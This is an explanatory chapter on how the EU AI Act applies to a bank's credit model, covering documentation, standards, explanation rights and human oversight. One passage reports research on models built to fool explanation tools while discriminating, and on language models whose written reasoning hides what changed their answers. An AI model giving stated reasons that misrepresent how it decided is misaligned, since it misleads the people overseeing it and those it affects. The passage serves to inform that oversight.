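The technical documentation describes a model, while the quality management system covers how the company works. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, serious incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. For example, the technical documentation might report that version 3.1 passed a test for age bias, and the quality management documents would specify who must run that test on version 3.2 and who can stop the release if it fails.

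A bank that builds its own model has less to document. Article 17(4) treats financial institutions as meeting most of the quality management duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still meet its requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

Under Article 72, the vendor must also plan how it will collect and analyse data on the model's performance for as long as the model is in use. This is hard for credit models. Only the bank knows whether borrowers repaid, so the contract should oblige it to share that information with the vendor. Nobody has repayment data on refused applicants, because they never received the loan. Mistaken refusals are therefore far harder to detect than mistaken approvals. If the vendor measures only defaults, a model that turns away thousands of reliable borrowers could still appear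 to perform excellently.

### The bank's own assessment

Before it first uses the model, the bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes where in the lending process the bank will use the model, how often and for how long, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It also explains how the bank will organise human oversight and what it will do if such harm occurs, including how people can complain. The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

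Much of this depends on the vendor, since Article 27 requires the bank to take the instructions for use into account when it identifies risks. But an assessment copied from the vendor's brochure would leave out facts that the bank knows and the vendor does not, such as the cut-off of 600 that the bank chose and whether the applicants it refuses can borrow elsewhere.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

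Article 18 requires the vendor to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and its declaration of conformity for ten years after it places the system on the market. The Act is unclear on whether selling later copies of the same version restarts this period, so a careful vendor would count from the last sale. If the vendor goes bankrupt, national law determines how the documents stay available.

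The vendor's logs may be gone after six months. An authority that investigates in 2031 could then read in detail how the vendor meant version 3.1 to work, but could not check what it did in the roof-loan applicant's case. Keeping design documentation longer than logs suits product safety law, where the usual question is whether a design was defective, but it is much less suited to people who want to contest individual decisions.

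### What the AI Omnibus simplified

Most of the relief went to smaller companies:

- SMEs and small mid-caps may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and outside assessors have to accept.
- SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises may meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way. Previously only microenterprises could do so. Small mid-caps do not get this option, although Article 17(2) now mentions them when it requires quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size.
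- Deployers of any size may refer to, or copy from, their data protection impact assessment under the GDPR when they assess fundamental rights.
- Providers of any size get a voluntary template for the post-market monitoring plan in place of a binding one. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the rules for credit models apply.

The small vendor in the loan case could use the form and, if it is independent, the simplified quality management too. The bank gains only the right to reuse its data protection work. That saves time, but the reused work may miss discrimination, because a data protection assessment starts from how the bank handles personal data. A bank can handle data impeccably while its model refuses a disproportionate number of applicants from one ethnic group.

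These four changes affect form more than substance, and the vendor must still supply every element of Annex IV. A cut to the registration requirements goes further, because providers that claim an exemption under Article 6(3) no longer have to publish a short summary of their grounds or the countries where they sell the system. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and researchers can now see only which condition a provider relies on, not why.

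### Why the vendor assesses itself

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider establishes, before sale, that its system meets the requirements. For a credit model, the Act prescribes internal control, which is set out in Annex VI and involves no outside review. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

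The same procedure applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A biometric provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied cited harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Products under Annex I follow the procedures in their sectoral laws, many of which involve notified bodies.

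Recital 125 of the AI Act explains that legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but little of the risks that other AI systems pose. That was a fair reason in 2024, when few assessors could have said what a thorough examination of a hiring or credit model involved. But assessors will gain experience, and the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other areas later. There is no sign in the AI Omnibus that this will happen soon. Its new list of codes, which defines what notified bodies may assess, covers only one Annex III area, biometrics.

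Until that changes, the CE marking on a credit model means that the vendor has declared its own model compliant. The declaration gives some assurance, because the vendor can be fined if it is false and must keep the supporting documents for ten years, although an authority has to ask to see them.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The AI Act's requirements are broad. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what is appropriate for credit. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the European Commission describes how they come about. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first to have completed the process:

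1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that cover particular legal requirements. Its request of May 2023 now covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts write the text in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. They join through their national standards bodies. A working group on "operational aspects" drafted EN 18286, as CEN's *prEN 18286*, the catalogue entry for the draft, records.
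3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies circulate the draft for comment and vote on it. The enquiry on EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025.
4. **Approval and publication.** CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July.
5. **Review.** The Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law.
6. **Citation.** If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

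Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Ordinarily, a vendor has to show that its system meets a requirement, but if the vendor has followed a cited standard that covers the requirement, the authority has to show that the system fails it. The annex to a cited standard lists the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption applies only if the vendor followed the standard, and under internal control nobody outside the company has checked that it did. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as test results showing that the model fails for older applicants. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so it gives the bank no defence under the GDPR or anti-discrimination law.

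According to European Parliament Research, the other standards for high-risk systems, including prEN 18229-1 on logging and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, were still in development in October. In December 2026, a vendor therefore has a finished standard for running its company but none for the model itself.

### What presumption does EN 18286 give?

The wording of Article 40 suggests that EN 18286 has a more modest effect than CEN-CENELEC claims. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything" and links the standard especially to Article 17.

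Under Article 40(1), high-risk AI systems that conform to cited standards are presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), as far as the standards cover them. In its standardisation request, the European Commission likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. On the plain wording, then, a vendor that fully follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The wording also fits EN 18286 poorly because Article 40(1) is about AI systems, while the standard sets requirements for organisations.

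The AI Omnibus could have fixed this, but it left Article 40(1) unchanged. In Article 40(2), it added an instruction to the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. The new text refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3. The drafters apparently assumed that the presumption already extended to Section 3, or soon would.

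EN 18286 probably gives no presumption for Article 17, although a court might read Article 40 more generously. A vendor could make a respectable case that it does, because legislators had Section 3 in mind, the Commission asked for a quality management standard and cited it, and the citation would achieve very little if it had no effect on Article 17. But the presumption comes from Article 40(1), and an instruction about future requests does not itself create one. The text of Article 40(1) is clear, and legislators left it unchanged in 2026 when they amended the paragraph below it. The standard could support a presumption for a requirement in Articles 8 to 15, such as risk management, but only as far as its annex and the citation cover that requirement.

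On 23 July, BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard would provide a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not cited the standard at that date, so it could not give any presumption. CEN-CENELEC's claim that companies will have "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" is easier to defend.

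The difference may seldom matter in practice, because a market surveillance authority that finds a vendor working to the cited standard will probably look for problems elsewhere first. If a case did reach court, the vendor would need evidence that its procedures met Article 17 itself. Records showing that a failed bias test stopped a release would help more than a certificate.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

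ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission considered whether it was suitable for Article 17 but concluded that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so it requested a new standard.

BSI (2026) compares Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a set of slides. It finds that neither standard covers three of the article's requirements: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents and communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses data management, but through controls that a company can select, whereas Article 17 makes it compulsory. BSI sells standards and related services, so it has an interest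 in persuading companies that they need another one, but readers can check these points against Article 17.

ISO 9001 and the AI Act also differ in their general approach to quality. According to the slides, ISO 9000, which provides the vocabulary for ISO 9001, measures quality by how well something fulfils requirements, including those of customers. The vendor's customer is the bank, which may be happy with a model that refuses every doubtful applicant. The AI Act is also concerned with the applicant, who is not a customer of the vendor or, at that point, of the bank.

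The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", the vendor would work out who a wrong refusal would harm, and under "measure" it would test how often the model errs for different groups. The framework is voluntary, NIST does not certify anyone against it, and following it too gives no presumption of conformity in the EU.

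ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are useful to a company that sells in Europe. Annex IV requires a vendor that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail how it met the requirements, and to list the other standards and specifications it used. Work done under either document belongs in that description. It can be persuasive evidence, but the vendor still has to prove that it met the requirements.

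### Objections to the standards process

The easiest complaint to document is that the 2025 deadlines were missed, which helped to delay the high-risk rules. The Commission is partly to blame. It requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the experts began work while the requirements were still changing. The pace has since improved. CEN's catalogue had forecast that EN 18286 would be published on 31 January 2027, but it appeared six months earlier. The forecast for the logging standard may prove just as pessimistic. However, a shorter procedure gives organisations with few staff less time to read a long draft and object to it.

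JTC 21 is open to experts from industry, academia and civil society, but they need funding to attend years of meetings. A debt-advice charity usually can't treat this as a business expense the way a large software company can. The European Commission points to the funding it provides, including over €7 million that the StandICT.eu programme has given to more than 900 experts. That money covers digital standards of every kind and averages roughly €8,000 per expert, which would not fund a charity's participation for long.

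Outside organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can also comment on draft standards, but the national standards bodies hold the votes. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 such organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer body ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Knowing which clauses changed as a result would be more reassuring.

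Outsiders have trouble finding that out. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to cite them.

The deepest objection is that some of the questions are not technical. A test might show that the credit model wrongly refuses 8% of reliable borrowers in one ethnic group and 12% in another. Engineers can measure the gap, but whether it is acceptable is a question about equality. If a standard set a maximum gap of five percentage points, the vendor could use it to support a presumption of conformity, and an unelected committee would have decided how much unequal treatment the law allows. If the standard only required the vendor to choose a limit and give reasons, the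 vendor would make that decision.

Defenders of the process can point to several checks. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advisers, but do not write the text, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. The standards remain voluntary. Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the harmonised standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Those specifications carry the same presumption of conformity. But these checks depend heavily on the Commission, which has been under pressure to get overdue standards into use.

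A sensible division of labour would have standards specify how to measure error rates, for which groups, and who must sign the result, and leave legislators and courts to decide how large a gap is lawful. Engineers have expertise in measurement and sign-off, and common methods would let an authority compare different vendors' models. Even if a standard set a limit, the applicant could still sue the bank for discrimination, and the court would apply equality law to the 12%.

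## What explanation is owed to the person affected?

The vendor's documents describe the credit model for authorities and the bank, but they don't explain why the bank refused this applicant's loan. The applicant can seek an explanation under two main provisions. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's highest court has interpreted the GDPR right, and its reasoning will probably influence how courts read Article 86.

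### Article 86, element by element

The European Parliament added Article 86 in 2023 to a law that was otherwise mostly about product safety. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call Article 86 the only right in the Act that belongs to affected people in the strict sense.

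The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except the safety components of critical infrastructure in point 2. Credit scoring is in point 5(b), so the roof loan qualifies. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI medical device has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because medical devices come under Annex I. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators also exclude systems that a provider has taken out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3). They sensibly add that a company using a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty by saying it used the system only for preparatory work.

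The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the deployer to have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. How much the output must have counted is open to argument. Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on the output, so a bank could argue that its officer weighed the score along with much else. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider reading, which covers any use that by its nature can substantially influence the result, because they think legislators must have meant Article 86 to add something to the GDPR. Wendehorst had proposed such a right before Parliament adopted one, so her preference for a generous reading is unsurprising, but that reading also fits the text better, because Article 86 does not contain the word "mainly" and a recital cannot override an article. If the officer sees a score of 540 and signs, the applicant is covered on either reading.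 If the officer would have refused the loan without any score, the applicant may need the wider reading.

The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore does not have to prove it before asking for an explanation.

The bank, as deployer, must explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. For the roof loan, the role includes the score of 540, the cut-off of 600 and whether the officer was free to depart from them. The main elements are the grounds for the refusal, which can include factors that were not inputs to the model, such as an officer's doubts about a payslip. The vendor owes the applicant no explanation under Article 86, though the bank will need the information that the vendor must give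 it under Article 13.

Article 86 sets no deadline and doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, asks for guidelines telling companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the AI Act, including biased data and poor validation. That goes further than Article 86 does. An explanation of the system's role should show whether a person could overturn the score, but the vendor's validation tests are hardly a main element of a decision about one loan.

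Article 26(11) requires the bank to disclose that it uses a high-risk system, even if the system only assists with the decision, because an applicant who does not know about the model will not ask about it. If the bank does not disclose this, Wendehorst and Dorffner would require it to set out how it reached the decision wherever there are objective signs that it used such a system. These signs include how common such systems are in the sector. This would help applicants a lot, but it depends on duties in national law that some courts may not accept.

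### When other EU law takes over

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. But "to the extent" suggests that the GDPR may displace Article 86 only in part. For example, the GDPR could govern the explanation of the model's logic while Article 86 still covered what the officer added.

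Article 86 may add even less to consumer credit law. Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which national rules were due to implement from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, even if the processing was not the sole basis for the refusal. Article 86 will probably matter more to rejected job applicants, most of whom have no comparable right in sectoral law.

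### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 formally still applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

An applicant will probably be unable to use the Article 86 right to an explanation before 2 December 2027. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules among those that start in December 2027. The applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so the right applies to any system on that list even before the classification rule takes effect.

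Even if a court accepted that, the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) would remain an obstacle. Only the Act's prohibitions apply to those systems, so Article 86 does not. Every credit model in use today is exempt until its design changes significantly. The applicant's best answer is that the European Union, in recital 39, presents the exemption as a way to give providers more time, and a bank needs little time to prepare to explain a loan refusal. But the exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so the bank has the stronger case.

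The exemption can continue long after 2027. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned before the Omnibus passed that some sensitive systems might stay outside the Act permanently. In the loan case, the vendor first sells its model in January 2028 and the bank refuses the loan that March, so Article 86 applies. Someone refused on the same day by another bank, using a model from 2026 that hasn't changed since, would have to rely on the GDPR or consumer credit law.

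If the bank ignores a valid request, the sanction is uncertain. Article 99(4) sets no fine for breaching Article 86, so any penalty depends on national law. The applicant could also sue for damages, but these would be hard to calculate because, as Wendehorst and Dorffner point out, the loss would consist mainly of a worse chance of challenging the refusal.

### The GDPR right and a €10 phone contract

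Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to information about the logic involved and the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. This applies "at least" to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether the roof loan decision is one of these depends on how much the officer contributed. However, under the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

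In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the organisation must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

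An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK went to court again, in Vienna, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also list other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

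The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK could understand which data it had used and how they led to the result. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, but left that to the Vienna court.

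Giving the person a formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because the right exists to let people express their view and contest the decision. Few applicants could tell from a list of coefficients whether to dispute a late payment or send in a newer payslip. Formulas are still relevant after the judgment, since an authority or an expert may need one to check whether a simpler explanation is true.

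The Court gave CK fewer ways to check the agency's profiling than the expert had proposed. People can verify their own data through the ordinary right of access, and the agency had to explain why its actual profiling differed from the favourable score it had disclosed. But the Court did not order the agency to give CK a year of other people's scores.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The bank therefore cannot refuse an explanation simply by citing a confidentiality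 clause in its contract with the vendor.

### The older dispute

Lawyers had disagreed for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected the idea in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The right to an explanation of a decision appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. They also argued that the GDPR's phrases "logic involved" and "envisaged consequences" refer to how a system works in general, which a company can describe before it makes any decision.

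Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and help that person use their other rights. Opinion gradually moved toward this view. Shortly before the AI Act was adopted, the research programme AlgoSoc noted that an Advocate General, who advises the Court, had read Article 15(1)(h) as covering the reasons for a particular result. Yet the journal article *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still described the existence of a true right to explanation in the GDPR as contested.

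*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* establishes that people have a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, and that a general description of the system is not enough. The judgment does not decide what explanation a bank owes under the GDPR when an officer contributes substantially to the refusal, and it leaves the amount of detail to national courts. BEUC would apply the judgment's standard to Article 86, because both that article and the GDPR provision require something "meaningful" and are meant to help people use other rights. The argument is persuasive that an explanation must be clear and honest about the real procedure. It is weaker on what the explanation must contain, because Article 86 words that requirement differently.

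### What the technical methods deliver

A bank cannot explain the procedure "actually applied" unless it knows how the model reached 540. With a simple model, this is easy. Suppose that version 3.1 adds up points for three facts, and that the average applicant scores 620:

| Fact | This applicant | Average applicant | Points | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing repayments as a share of net income | 44% | 30% | −5 per percentage point | −70 |
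| Late payments in the past two years | 2 | 0.5 | −20 each | −30 |
| Years in current job | 9 | 5 | +5 per year | +20 |

The effects add up to the whole difference from the average: 620 − 70 − 30 + 20 = 540. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it divides a model's result among the facts that went into it.

Most credit models are more complicated, and one fact may matter only in combination with another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a widely used method for explaining such models. It is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The software starts from the average score, adds the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It averages these changes over every possible order, or estimates the average from a sample. For the simple model above,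 the order makes no difference and SHAP gives the figures in the last column of the table.

The figures are easy to misread. Suppose that in another model, high repayments and late payments lower the score by 50 points when they occur together, but neither lowers it alone. SHAP assigns −25 to each. An applicant might conclude that a clean payment history would have added 25 points, when it would have added all 50.

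They also depend on which applicant the bank uses for comparison. Suppose it compares the roof-loan applicant with a typical successful one, who spends 25% of income on repayments, has no late payments and has been in the job for five years. The starting score is then 655, and the effect of the repayments grows from −70 to −95, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both figures are correct, but the applicant learns very little from a letter that gives either one without naming the comparison.

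*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many randomly altered copies of the application and scores them with the model. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula approximates the model for applications similar to this one and may be badly wrong for others. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations.

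A counterfactual states what would have changed the outcome. The applicant has a net income of €2,500 a month and repayments of €1,100. If the repayments had been €800, or 32% of income, the score would have been 600. Without the late payments, the score would have been only 580, but reducing repayments to €1,000 as well would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended this type of explanation for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because the company does not have to reveal the model.

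Counterfactual explanation is the method closest to what the Court suggested, and it gives the applicant something to act on. It also lets the company choose what to mention, because there are usually many possible counterfactuals. A bank whose model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes could truthfully mention only repayments. The Court's requirement that people can understand which of their data the company used is an important check on this.

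The vendor could avoid much of this by selling a model that people can read directly, such as the three-line scorecard above. Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). According to Rudin, a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that simpler models are usually less accurate on well-structured data, and credit files are mostly well structured. A scorecard with 200 lines would still confuse most applicants, but the bank could be sure that its summary came from the real calculation.

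### Plausible explanations that do not match the model

Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), applied six of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on several datasets, including one of German loan records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, and sometimes on whether a feature helped or hurt. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements in their work and tended to resolve them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A bank that tried several methods and reported the one that looked best would find it hard to show that it had explained the procedure "actually applied".

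A dishonest vendor could also build a model to deceive explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial copies these methods generate. One of them classified German loan applicants by gender, yet LIME, and to a lesser extent SHAP, attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. The experiments do not measure how often vendors cheat, but they show that a clean attribution report is weak evidence against discrimination when the company that built the model has a reason to hide it.

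Language models add a further problem, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with arguments that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

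Developers have since replaced both models, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The tests also used exam-style questions, not loan files. Even so, the results are good grounds for not accepting a language model's stated reasons as proof of how it decided. If a bank uses a language model only to draft letters about another model's score, the risk is that the drafting model will fill gaps in its information with guesses, because it has no access to the calculation unless the bank supplies it.

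Counterfactuals have an advantage here because the bank can test them. It can change the repayments to €800 in the stored copy of the application, run version 3.1 again and see whether the score reaches 600. This tests only that one statement, and the bank needs the stored application and the same model version to do it. When the model is complex, the bank cannot test an attribution of −70 as directly.

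### Two letters about the roof loan

Many applicants will recognise the tone of this first letter:

> Our automated credit assessment considers your income, existing commitments, payment history and other relevant factors. Your score did not meet our lending criteria, so we cannot offer you a loan. The way our supplier calculates the score is a trade secret.

The letter would probably fail under both the GDPR and Article 86. The applicant cannot tell from "other relevant factors" which data the bank used. The letter also does not connect any fact to the result or mention the officer. The bank decides the trade secret question itself, when it should submit the disputed information to the authority or a court. Attaching the table of points would add information, but the applicant would still have to work out what it meant.

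The second letter is longer but needs no more technical knowledge:

> We refused your application for a €15,000 loan on 14 March 2028. A credit model that we buy from another company gave you 540 points, and we normally refuse applications below 600. A loan officer then checked your file. The officer could have approved the loan but agreed with the score, because your existing repayments are high for your income. The model used three facts: you pay €1,100 a month on other debts out of a net income of €2,500, you made two late payments in the past two years, and you have been in your job for nine years. The first two lowered your score and the third raised it. Your repayments made the biggest difference. At €800 a month, with everything else the same, you would have scored 600. Without the late payments you would have scored 580, still below our limit. The late payments come from a credit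 agency, and the other figures come from your application. If anything is wrong or missing, please tell us, and another officer will reconsider your application.

This letter would probably satisfy both laws. It identifies the data, explains what the model and the officer each did, and gives the main ground for the refusal. The applicant can see what to dispute. If one of the late payments was the agency's mistake, correcting it would add 20 points, which is not enough alone but may persuade the officer. The applicant can also check the three facts against consumer credit law, which, as Wendehorst and Dorffner note, bars lenders from using sensitive data such as health information in these assessments.

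If the model had used 40 facts instead of three, the bank would have had to say which kinds of data the model used, then focus on those that mattered most and on counterfactuals it had tested.

The letter must also be true to be adequate, and the sentence about the officer is the hardest to verify. The log records the score at 10:42 and the refusal at 11:05. The officer could have checked the file in those 23 minutes, but may have spent them on something else.

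## What does the law count as human oversight?

Under two EU laws, it matters what the officer could do, and did, in the 23 minutes between the score and the refusal. A bank can comply with either law and still break the other, because Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act are about whether people are able to oversee the credit model, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how much a person contributed to the decision.

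### What the vendor builds and what the bank organises

The AI Omnibus did not change Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, shows. A high-risk system's design, including its screens and controls, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the vendor sells the score as advice, it can foresee that some banks will treat a score of 540 as an automatic refusal.

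Article 14(3) requires the vendor to identify the oversight measures before it sells the model. The vendor can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as blocking the officer's signature until the officer has opened the applicant's file. It can also leave measures to the bank, such as a limit on how many refusals one officer handles in a day. Either type or both will do, as long as the measures match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

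A vendor can avoid the expense of a built-in control by adding a sentence to the instructions, which costs almost nothing and moves the work to the bank. Article 14 doesn't clearly rank one type of measure above the other. But a vendor that left everything to the bank would still have to show that its design allows effective oversight, which is hard if the officer's screen shows only a score.

### Five abilities

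Under Article 14(4), the vendor must supply the model in a way that enables the bank's overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability | What it could involve in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the vendor tested the model mostly on salaried employees, and notices when refusals of self-employed applicants double |
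| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes real files in which the score was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows that 540 estimates the risk of a missed payment within a year, not the applicant's honesty |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | The officer can approve the loan despite the score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A supervisor can halt the model when the credit agency's nightly update fails |

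The second ability only requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, not to resist it. A vendor could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. But people can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score, and experiments on reviewers have measured how often they do.

An override button may also be less useful if overriding a score takes much more work than accepting it. If an officer can accept a score with one click but needs a page of reasons and a manager's signature to override it, the design discourages overrides.

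Stopping a credit model leaves people waiting for a decision, and if the bank's software treats a missing score as a refusal, it harms the applicants it should protect. This problem rarely arises in product safety law. A lift, for example, is safe when it stands still with its doors open. The vendor and the bank should agree that applications go to loan officers while the model is down.

### No general duty to approve each decision

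Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene. It does not require a person to approve each refusal, so a bank could let a model refuse loans on its own while a supervisor monitors the results, reverses individual refusals and can switch the model off.

The exception is remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national legislators can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Under Article 26(10), police who use such systems on recorded footage may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output. Legislators included no similar requirement in the AI Act for a person to decide each credit case.

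The vendor can still create such a duty through its instructions for use, which the bank must follow. If the instructions require an officer to examine every low score, the bank must arrange this, though Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise its own staff and resources to do so.

There are good reasons not to require human approval of every decision. A supervisor who reviews a month of refusals can notice that one postcode has unusually many, which no officer would learn from a single file. But the supervisor will never notice that the model misread one applicant's payslip. A single error can lose someone a loan, so a bank needs some way to catch both kinds of problem.

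### Who may oversee the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these terms. Competence would presumably include knowing how to judge a loan application, and training would presumably cover this model's particular weaknesses. An officer has authority if the bank will honour an approval that goes against the score. Support is the broadest term, and almost certainly includes enough time and access to the file.

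Officers may have the authority to override the model in their job descriptions but not in practice. If managers praise them for speed and question them about every override, they will soon learn to agree with the model.

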